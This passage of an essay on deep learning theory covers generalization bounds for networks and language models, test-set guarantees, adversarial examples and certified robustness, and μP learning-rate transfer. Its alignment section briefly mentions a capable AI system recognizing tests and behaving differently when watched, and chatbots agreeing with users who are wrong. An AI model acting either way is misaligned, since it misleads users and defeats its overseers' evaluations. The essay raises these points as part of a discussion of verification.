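PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") date from the 1990s and apply to the average error of networks drawn from a probability distribution. If one weight is 0.73182 but the network works equally well with any value between 0.7 and 0.8, the later digits don't matter, and they don't increase a PAC-Bayes bound. In the formula, ln(1/P(h)) is replaced by KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q, the distribution chosen after training, is from P, the distribution fixed beforehand. A network in a flat region of the loss tolerates larger changes to its weights, so it can have a wider Q and a smaller bound.

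In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method on networks that had far more parameters than training examples and were trained to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. For networks with random noise added to their weights, they guaranteed an error of at most about 16%, while the measured error was about 3%. The bound became vacuous when the labels were random, so it passed the test that the classical measures had failed.

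In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. By comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network in Zhang and colleagues' paper had a measured error of 10.7%. But Lotfi and colleagues used part of the training data to choose P for the 16.6% bound, which makes the method more like testing on held-out examples. When they chose P independently of the data, the bound was about 58%, still well below the 90% error of guessing.

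Error bounds are harder to prove for language models because the tokens in a text are not independent. One solution is to treat each document as a single example, but a model may have hundreds of times more parameters than there are documents. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds this way. According to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, this required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. Lotfi's group later treated each token, given the text before it, as a data point, and Finzi and colleagues improved on that method.

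Their bound on the gap is

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

V is the number of different tokens, and C is roughly the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The quantization gap is the extra loss from storing each parameter with only a few bits. Finzi and colleagues considered models with one parameter for every 20 training tokens, about the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. With 50,000 different tokens and three bits per parameter, C is about 0.1, and the terms are roughly as follows:

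| Source of the term | Size (nats per token) | Does it shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the compressed model, C ln V | 1.2 | No |
| Limiting the worst possible loss, √(2C) | 0.5 | No |
| Rounding the parameters | 0.1 | Yes |
| Variation in the loss, Σ√C | 0.03 | Yes |
| Total | 1.8 | |

A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. The typical training loss is about 2 nats per token, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 on new text, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. In terms of perplexity, the model is in effect choosing between about 7 tokens on its training text, and the bound guarantees at most about 45 on new text, compared with 50,000 for guessing. But when a model sees each piece of text only once or a few times, the gap engineers observe between training loss and loss on new text is tiny, so a bound of 1.8 nats is still far above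 it.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models, starting at 70 million parameters. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion, because it did not compress properly. The guaranteed loss fell as the models grew. Much of the drop came from lower training loss, since the two largest terms in the gap stay the same at a fixed number of bits per parameter.

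To argue that these terms can shrink too, they estimated how much information a model takes from its training text. The estimate uses a thought experiment in which a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the text one token at a time, using fewer bits for tokens the model predicts well, and after each token both train their models on it. The receiver ends up with the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the bits needed to send the same text with the finished model, estimates the information in the model itself. This difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

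For the Pythia models, this quantity grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, absorbed about 10 times as much information, or a tenth as much per token. A bound based on this estimate therefore tightens as models grow. At the sizes tested, it was weaker than the bound based on file size, but if the trend continued, it would become the stronger of the two at roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters.

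The calculation starts from the measured loss curve, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why models absorb so little information. The guarantee also covers only a compressed and slightly altered model, and it applies to new next tokens after the contexts in the training text, not to entirely new documents.

### Did deep learning need a new theory?

LawrenceC (2026), in the AI Alignment Forum essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, argues that the random-label paper "arguably killed classical deep learning theory", while admitting that "killed" is an exaggeration. LawrenceC recalls that in early 2016 researchers were cautiously optimistic about finding the sense in which networks were simple and deriving practical bounds from it. A commenter objected that weighted bounds and PAC-Bayes were already in a standard 2014 textbook, and that the experiment does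 not defeat them.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* soon softened the criticism, after its author reread the literature and talked to former collaborators. But it did so only for theories of very wide and very deep networks, which are a different programme from worst-case bounds, and the criticism of the classical bounds stands.

Wilson's position is close to the commenter's. He argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization, because theorists already had the right tools and too few people used them. Flexible models generalize, on his account, if they also prefer simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 trained to minimize

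misfit + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 1,024 times as much as an equally large constant term. Given points on a straight line, the polynomial stays close to the line. Given pure noise, it can still pass through every point. It therefore behaves like the networks in the random-label experiment, and nobody finds polynomials mysterious. Wilson and a colleague also reproduced the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a method related to kernel machines.

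Wilson doubts that gradient descent is the main source of this preference for simplicity. He cites a 2022 study in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss. These networks generalized competitively with trained ones. If most weight settings that fit the data also generalize, training does not need to be especially good at avoiding those that don't. Wilson thinks larger networks have even more settings that generalize, but he calls the reason an open question.

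Sterkenburg and colleagues think this account leaves a gap. The classical theorems show that learning from an inflexible set of models is safe whatever the data are like, but no comparable theorem shows that an individually simple model will generalize better than a complicated one. A compression bound is valid for any choice of weights P(h), but it is small only if some network that fits the data also has a short description. Whether such a network exists depends on the data, and here Lotfi and colleagues appealed to the structure of real datasets.

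They also object that simplicity depends on the language of the description. Wilson answers that a program of at most a few kilobytes can translate between programming languages, which is negligible beside the terabytes of data used in machine learning. This answer is convincing for large language models but less so for CIFAR-10. In the 5,000-bit example, one extra kilobyte would raise the bound from 0.19 to 0.30, and ten would raise it to 0.77.

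Wilson is right that the random-label experiment refuted no theorem, and that some old methods give valid bounds for large networks. But those bounds attribute generalization to compression without explaining why networks compress so well on real data. They also come too late to guide design, because an engineer has to train a network before measuring how far it compresses.

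## What testing can certify and what needs a proof

An engineer can bound a finished network's error rate by testing it on new examples. The bound is much tighter than those computed from training data, and it comes with a proof. This complicates the argument that high-stakes uses of deep learning require a theory. Rahimi wanted verifiable knowledge behind systems that affect people's health. Dalrymple (2023) goes further in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document for the British research agency ARIA, arguing that tests of advanced AI will be "insufficiently reliable for certification" and that mathematical proof offers a better foundation.

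### The guarantee that comes with a test set

Suppose someone tests a finished network on n new photographs, drawn at random from the source on which people will use it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured error is too low by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), and the same limit holds for a measured error that is too high. Adding the two gives

P(measured and true error differ by t or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

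Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of being wrong, and solve for t:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, t is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.014. If the network gets 5% of the photographs wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%.

This calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so it would hold even for one with a trillion parameters whose builders had no idea why it works. The inequality applies directly because training did not select the network for its score on these examples. A test set therefore provides a guarantee without any explanation, and for many purposes that guarantee is all a buyer needs.

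Testing is much less useful for rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A perfect score on 10,000 examples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the network fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million fresh examples with no failures.

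### New test sets and new hospitals

The guarantee requires that the test examples be drawn independently from the same source as the data the network will be used on, and that nobody has used them to choose the network. If someone has, a guarantee can still hold with a wider margin. For example, if a team scores 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 photographs and keeps the best, the bound has to cover all 1,000, and the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. But this assumes that the team settled on all 1,000 networks before seeing any scores, and researchers spent years designing networks to beat the latest scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

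To measure the harm from years of reusing the same test sets, Recht and colleagues built new ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. However, the networks that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too, which would be surprising if the latest designs had merely adapted to the old test sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and this unintended difference apparently lowered accuracy more than years of reuse had.

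Language models raise the worry about reuse in another form. They train on so much text that it is often unclear whether the test questions were in it, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

In medicine, the source of the data changes whenever a system moves to another hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured the probability that the network would give a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The probability was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

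Part of the reason was that 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Networks could identify an X-ray's institution almost perfectly, and ranking patients by institution alone would have scored 0.861. Nguyen gives a similar example, in which image classifiers recognize cows more readily on grass than on a beach.

The 0.931 was a correct measurement for that mixture of patients, and ten times as many held-out X-rays would only have made it more precise. Zech and colleagues found the problem without any theory, by testing somewhere else. Testing at each new hospital is the obvious remedy, but someone has to realize that the source of the X-rays has changed.

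Ideally, a network would report low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods of estimating confidence, four of them based on neural networks, on three artificial datasets in *Calibrated and uncertain?*. All six were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that predictions given an 80% probability came true about 80% of the time. But none of the neural network methods consistently became less certain far from the training data. The study is small, and the researchers warn against generalizing from it.

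A calculation in the same paper helps to explain how a method can be well calibrated and still overconfident. Suppose someone has seen a single example of some kind, and it belonged to class 1. The observed frequency of class 1 is then 100%, which is an unbiased estimate of its probability. Someone who assumed, before seeing any data, that every probability was equally likely would get a more cautious estimate of ⅔. Far from the training data, predictions depend almost entirely on such assumptions, and an ordinary test set cannot check them because it contains hardly any examples from there.

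### Inputs that someone chose to cause an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. The change can be too small for people to notice. A linear score shows why random testing misses such inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who changes every number by 1/255, or one brightness level, in the direction that increases the score raises it by 5.9. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. The attacker's change is nearly 400 times as effective, but it would practically never occur by chance. Deep networks are not linear, but for small changes an attacker can get much the same information from the gradient.

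The test-set guarantee remains true here, but it describes performance on the average input, while an attacker looks for the worst one. This difference hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but it matters a great deal for detecting malware, because attackers can keep altering their code until it gets through.

Researchers have proposed many defences and tested them against the attacks known at the time, but most later failed against stronger attacks, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The most successful defence without a proof was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Even then, the failure of one attack does not show that a better one would also fail.

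### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues studied a defence that comes with a proof. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, runs f on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If f gives this answer with probability p, and p is above ½, then g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than

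R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

The proof uses the worst classifier f that still gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves x in some direction, the worst f splits the inputs along a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. Because 90% of the copies fall on the near side, the boundary must lie 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x. If the attacker moves x by 0.3, about 75% of the copies still fall on the near side and g's answer stays the same. The share reaches 50% only when x reaches the boundary. Any other f with the same p does at least as well, and because this worst case exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

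The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size. It is hardly a theory of deep learning, though. Like the test-set bound, it relies on randomness that the engineer controls rather than on knowledge of the network.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower limit. This left at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate for an image. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Their results on ImageNet included the following:

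| Radius | Noise, σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test photographs that g classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. More noise allows larger radii but also hides more of the picture. An ordinary network of the same design gets about 76% right when nobody attacks it.

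The proof applies to each photograph separately, but the percentages are test results. Cohen and colleagues used 500 photographs, so by Hoeffding's inequality each percentage has a margin of error of about six points. The percentages apply only to photographs from the same source.

A certificate also covers only small changes to the image. A radius of 1 covers changing a single pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Changing every number in the image by one level, as in the linear example, moves the image a distance of 1.52, which is outside the radius. Sliding a typical photograph sideways by one pixel moves it much farther. The theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a network that confidently labels a cow as a horse can receive a certificate for that wrong answer. An attacker can also stay within the radius and push the vote so close to a tie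 that the practical version of g returns no answer.

### How far certificates had reached by 2026

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 71%, mainly by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying the picture.

Another kind of certificate requires no sampling. If the sign of a network's single output, f(x), gives the answer, and that output never changes by more than K times the distance the input moves, then no input change shorter than |f(x)|/K can flip the answer. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid K, but usually one far larger than necessary. With 32 layers and a limit of 1.5 for each, K is about 430,000, and the certified radius, |f(x)|/K, is too small to be useful.

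Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided this by training weight matrices that preserve all distances, so each has a limit of exactly 1. They also proved that a convolution on one channel of an image, with pixels that leave one edge returning at the opposite edge, preserves distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes the sign of its values, so the theorem led them to replace the architecture's convolutions with shifts.

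The resulting network had two billion parameters and a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1, up from 14.2% for the earlier network of this type in the same comparison. Its certificates do not carry the 0.1% chance of error. But its accuracy without an attack was only 41.0%, and the best networks without certificates had passed 90% years earlier. Certified accuracy was still rising with network size, so the gap may narrow, but few buyers would accept such a gap today.

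Cautious certificates are also hard to compare with test results. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to a system that detects attacks on computer networks. The system's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 points on one dataset. Part of the gap arises because the measured figure excludes inputs that the system got wrong even without an attack. The paper attributes the large margin to a cautious estimate based on only 200 noisy copies. But the attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger attacks might also narrow the gap.

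A small change is hard to define for language, since adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image that a user submits but leaves the accompanying text to future work. By 2019, exact verification, which determines whether any harmful change exists within a given radius, had scaled only to networks with about 100,000 units. Nguyen still describes formal verification as either difficult to scale to modern architectures or limited to tasks with a precise definition of correctness.

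Software is one such task. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes leaving the network unverified and having it write a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification. A simple checker then examines the proof. His group's success rates in 2025 were 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and newer models probably do better. A sorting program is easy to specify because its output must contain the same items as its input, in increasing order. Nobody can write a comparable specification for recognizing pneumonia, so this approach does not help with the X-rays.

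### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor means using clear terms, epistemic rigor means establishing scientific knowledge, and operational rigor means making systems perform reliably in use. Operational rigor rests on well-understood theory in aeronautics, but Nguyen argues that in AI it "substitutes" for understanding.

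Experience in medicine suggests that testing can substitute for theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Regulators approve drugs mainly on evidence from controlled trials and do not require a known mechanism. A trial is much like a test set, because its designers recruit new patients, fix the analysis in advance, and use statistics that require no theory of the body.

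Hospitals can test AI in the same way. In a Swedish trial that reported its first results in 2023, about 80,000 women were randomly assigned to breast cancer screening with or without the help of a deep learning system. Radiologists using the system found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. A theorem about the network would have added little to this evidence. Rahimi was right to ask for more than a benchmark score in health care, and a good trial provides it.

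Medicine has a good deal of theory even when the mechanism of a particular drug is unknown, which weakens the comparison with deep learning. Chemists know the structure of the molecule, and toxicologists know which organs to watch. Nguyen gives a related reason why people call deep learning, but not medicine, alchemy. When a network goes wrong, researchers often don't know whether to look for the cause in single units, the interaction of layers, the training method or the data.

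Trials also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Even if a trial of 3,000 patients finds no harm, the drug could still cause a fatal reaction in one patient per 1,000, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. AI companies can monitor their systems too, but they replace them every few months, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

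Probably the most important difference, which Nguyen identifies, is that ethics and cost prevent drug companies from running thousands of trials and adjusting the drug after each one, whereas AI developers routinely adjust their systems to raise benchmark scores. A system can then score well without having the quality the benchmark was meant to measure. For example, chatbots trained to please users may agree with them even when the users are wrong. Trials are therefore most convincing for a fixed system with a narrow task, like the one tested in Sweden.

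### Failures that nobody can wait for

Nguyen thinks operational rigor, which otherwise takes priority, becomes secondary in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity want. Alignment researchers have to establish what a powerful system will never do, such as help build a biological weapon. He argues that this requires knowing whether the system keeps its intended objectives outside its training conditions.

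Ruling out a failure that occurs once in a billion uses would take about three billion clean tests, and some failures are unacceptable even once. The tests would also have to resemble real use, but a capable system might recognize when it is being tested and behave differently. RESI, an institute whose founders include cryptographers, therefore argues that tests "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". This seems right for problems that are extremely rare or that appear only when the system is not being tested, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a test can show that a problem is rare in a given source of data.

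A proof may still be unavailable. A theorem about what an AI system will do to the world needs a mathematical description of the world, and ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* proposes to build models covering both physical phenomena and social life. The theorem would be only as good as the model, just as d'Alembert's proof about drag was sound but useless for designing aircraft.

Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, made a broader case for mathematics that November. *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) argues that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of a technology "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". By then he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He told Be Giant, in *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, that nobody yet has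 the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems whose answers they don't know. He wants to work out from the "pile of numbers" inside a network what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

Tsimerman is therefore asking for explanations at least as much as guarantees, which makes his position similar to Rahimi's. His argument is a good reason to try, but mathematicians' comfort with open problems is not evidence that this one has a usable solution. The institute's first full research semester doesn't begin until January 2027.

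The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has a more specific plan, which Winer (2026) describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC hopes to follow the structure that training builds into a neural network, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the network to reduce that estimate. The method would not need any examples of the failure. Similarly, anyone who knows that a slot machine has three independent reels, each with one winning position in 1,000, can calculate that the jackpot comes up once in a billion spins without ever seeing one.

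The result would be a predictive law for a single network, though not necessarily a proof. It would be useful only if it outperformed running the network on random inputs and counting the outcomes. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) made this their explicit goal in *Competing with sampling* and reported progress on simple networks with random weights and on trained two-layer networks.

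## Setting the learning rate by theory: a case where mathematics changed practice

The mathematics of very wide networks has changed how engineers choose the learning rate. They usually try several rates and keep the best, but this is too expensive when a single training run uses most of the budget. For large models, engineers had always guessed the settings from small ones, with results that *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls "hit-or-miss at best". The difficulty is that the best rate depends on the size of the model. When Yang, Hu and colleagues trained simple image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the best rate fell about tenfold as the hidden layers widened from 256 units to 8,192, and the best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest.

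### How the effect of a step grows with width

One of the paper's examples shows the cause. Take a network with one input x, one output, and a hidden layer of n units without any nonlinearity:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x

By convention, each input weight u starts at random with a variance of 1, and each output weight v with a variance of 1/n. This keeps the starting output about as large as the input at any width. Suppose that x = 1, the correct output is 1, and the output happens to start near 0. If the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent adds ηu to each v and ηv to each u. The new output is then about

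η(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + η(v₁² + … + vₙ²) ≈ ηn + η

The n values of u² average 1, so they add up to about n. The n values of v² average 1/n, so they add up to about 1. Updating the output weights therefore contributes the ηn, and updating the input weights contributes the much smaller η.

At width 100, a rate of 0.01 takes the output from 0 to about 1, the correct value. At width 10,000, the same rate takes it to 100. Cutting the rate to 0.0001 brings the output back to about 1, but the input weights then contribute only 0.01% of the change, down from 1%, so the first layer hardly learns and no single rate suits both layers.

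The remedy is to start each v with a variance of 1/n² and to use a rate of η/n for the output weights and ηn for the input weights. The v² now add up to about 1/n, and the new output is about

(η/n) × n + ηn × (1/n) = 2η

The width cancels out, so a learning rate of η = 0.5 takes the output from 0 to 1 in any wide network, and each layer contributes half of the change.

### Infinitely wide networks

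Theorists found such rules by asking what happens as a network's width goes to infinity. Physicists take a similar limit with gases. Simon and colleagues point out that the ideal gas law is derived for infinitely many particles but accurately describes real, finite amounts of gas.

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues worked out how networks train in the limit where the weights θ barely move from their starting values θ₀. The tiny changes still add up to a substantial change in the output, but a straight-line approximation becomes exact:

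f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

A network of this form, trained on squared error, is a kernel machine. Its similarity score, the neural tangent kernel, is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel treats two inputs as similar if a small change to the weights that raises the network's output for one also raises it for the other. The kernel stays fixed during training, so theorists can calculate how the network learns and predict its test error accurately. But the network's features, the responses of its hidden units to each input, also stay fixed, so calculations with the kernel often overestimate how much data real networks need.

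In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu classified the ways of scaling starting weights and learning rates with width. According to Simon and colleagues, every scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial leads to one of two limits, one with frozen features and one with changing features. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterization, or μP, leads to the limit with changing features, and makes the features in every layer change as much as possible without blowing up. The remedy above is μP for a tiny network. The conventional setup, with a single learning rate proportional to 1/n, leads to the frozen limit, as the neglected first layer in the example suggests.

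The same contrast appears in networks of modest size. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three target units. With a factor of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

### The scaling rules and a worked transfer

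If the width grows by a factor of m, μP changes the settings as follows:

| Setting | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the starting weights | Unchanged | ÷ m | ÷ m² |
| Learning rate, gradient descent | × m | Unchanged | ÷ m |
| Learning rate, Adam | Unchanged | ÷ m | ÷ m |

Conventional practice divides the variance of the output weights by m only, and uses one learning rate for everything.

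At each step, Adam changes every hidden weight by about the learning rate, η. If a unit has n inputs of about size 1 and the weight changes align with them, the unit's value changes by about ηn, so doubling the width requires halving the rate to keep that change the same size. If the weight changes were unrelated to the inputs, their effects would mostly cancel, and the unit's value would change by only about η√n. μP assumes that they align, and much of the later dispute concerns this assumption.

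Suppose an engineer finds that 0.004 is the best Adam learning rate for a transformer of width 256 and wants to train one of width 4,096, so m = 16. The engineer keeps 0.004 for the wide model's input weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and uses 0.00025 for its hidden and output weights. If the narrow model's hidden and output weights both started with a standard deviation of 0.0625, the wide model's hidden weights start with 0.0156 and its output weights with 0.0039. The engineer can then train the wide model once, without tuning it first.

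Transformers also need a change to how attention scores are scaled. Each score starts as the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists of d numbers. Engineers normally divide this sum by √d, which is right for unrelated lists, but training makes the lists correlated, so μP divides by d.

### Tuning GPT-3 on a small copy

Yang and colleagues tested the method on several language models. They tuned a small version of each, copied the settings to the full-size model, and compared the result with a baseline:

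| Full-size model | Small version | With copied settings | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Score of 35.3 | 35.0, tuned directly |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Loss of 1.683 | 1.731, published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Loss of 1.98 | 2.03, original settings |

The translation test is the fairest comparison because both methods had the same amount of computation, enough for 64 trials on the small model or five on the full-size one. Yang and colleagues repeated the whole search 25 times, and the table gives the median score. The bigger advantage of copying settings was reliability. The 25th-percentile score was 35.3 with copied settings and 33.6 with direct search. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

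Tuning for BERT-large took about as much compute as training it once. For a GPT-3 model of width 4,096, the researchers tuned a version of width 256, and the search used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The result was comparable to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, though it did worse than the published model of its own size on one test of completing passages from a few examples. The GPT-3 comparison is less clean because the baseline used a different kind of attention by mistake. The new model also used a more precise number format, since training kept diverging without it. Some of the gain may also have come from tuning a model that had previously taken too much compute to tune. That would still count in favour of μP, which made the tuning practical.

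The method transfers settings for the learning rate and its schedule, the starting weights, and constants that multiply a layer's output. Yang and colleagues excluded settings that mainly prevent overfitting, including weight decay, because their best values depend on the data as well as the size of the model. They also transferred settings across batch size, length of training and depth, but justified this only with experiments.

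### Deeper networks, and who uses the method

Depth turned out to need its own rule. Theorists proposed multiplying the output of each transformer block by L^(−α) before the shortcut adds it to the input, where L is the number of layers and α is between ½ and 1. In 2023 Yang and other colleagues argued that ½ worked best in practice and that true transfer across depth was impossible for any α. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues tried both ½ and 1 on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with α = 1. They call this version CompleteP.

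Their explanation again involves frozen features. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights in a row, a and b. An update changes the product ab by aΔb + bΔa + ΔaΔb. To keep the total change steady as the number of layers L grows, each weight's change must scale as L^(α−1). If α = ½, going from 1 layer to 100 makes the changes ten times smaller, and the last term shrinks tenfold relative to the others. Each block in a very deep network therefore behaves as if it were linear in its weights. If α = 1, the changes don't shrink, and the last term stays the same size relative to the others. This heuristic argument favors α = 1 but doesn't prove that learning rates will transfer.

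In networks with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that convert to and from tokens, CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation at the best shape (32 layers) and 34.4% less at 179 layers. However, Dey and colleagues also found that the exact learning rate mattered much less when they trained on a realistic amount of data with well-chosen batch sizes and weight decay.

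The evidence on who uses μP is partly indirect. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) cite several language models whose published recipes used variants of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. For commercial models they have only hints. Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, configuration files for Grok-2 suggest μP, and the GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, which had co-authors from OpenAI. That citation doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with μP. According to Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, results elsewhere have been mixed.

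### How much the theory contributed

One objection is that this result didn't require the theory of infinitely wide networks. The two-layer calculation above uses only school algebra, and an engineer could have trained networks at several widths and fitted a curve to the best learning rates.

Such a curve would have been useful, but it would have given only one rate for the whole network. A conventional transformer of width 8,192 did worse than one using μP even after Yang and colleagues tuned its learning rate, because no single rate suited all its layers. Engineers could have found separate rules for each kind of layer by experiment, but mostly they hadn't. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) still described a single rate for every layer as the "overwhelmingly dominant" practice. The toy calculation is easy once someone has a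 reason to ask how each layer's update scales, and the study of infinite width supplied that reason.

Everett and colleagues raise a harder objection, that μP is not the only scaling that works. They trained tens of thousands of transformers with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using four ways of scaling the starting weights. With a suitable learning rate for each kind of layer, settings transferred under all four, though one needed a fix for rounding problems in the largest models. The losses for the largest models trained with Adam show how much the comparison depends on tuning:

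| Starting weights | One rate for all layers | Separate rates | Separate rates, with tuned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

Everett and colleagues argue that the GPT-3 experiment in effect compared the bottom right figure with the top left one, which makes μP look better. When both methods were treated equally, the conventional starting weights performed better. A conventional model with 15.3 billion parameters even outperformed the μP model with 26.8 billion.

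This counts more against μP as a complete package than against the theory. For conventional starting weights, Everett and colleagues recommend leaving the rate unchanged for the input weights and dividing it by m for the hidden and output weights, as in the Adam row of the μP rules. Only the smaller starting output weights turned out to be unnecessary. Yang and Hu's theory had implied that a network could not keep learning features at infinite width without them, but that conclusion relied on an assumption about how changes in earlier layers line up with the starting output weights. Everett and colleagues relaxed the assumption and derived new rules. They also tried rules that assume the updates don't line up with the inputs at all. With μP, these gave slightly lower losses, but the best rate again fell with width, so it no longer transferred.

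Their main experiments left out weight decay, which Kosson and colleagues think is the main reason learning rates transfer between model sizes. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. When μP divides η by m, it also weakens the decay, unless the engineer multiplies λ by m. Several groups had noticed that learning rates transfer well only with this adjustment, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed it on language models with up to a billion parameters.

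After enough training, weight decay and updates balance, and each step then changes the weights by a proportion that depends only on ηλ. The compensation keeps ηλ, and therefore this proportion, the same at every width. But μP requires the proportion to fall as 1/√m, so it should be a quarter as large in a model 16 times as wide.

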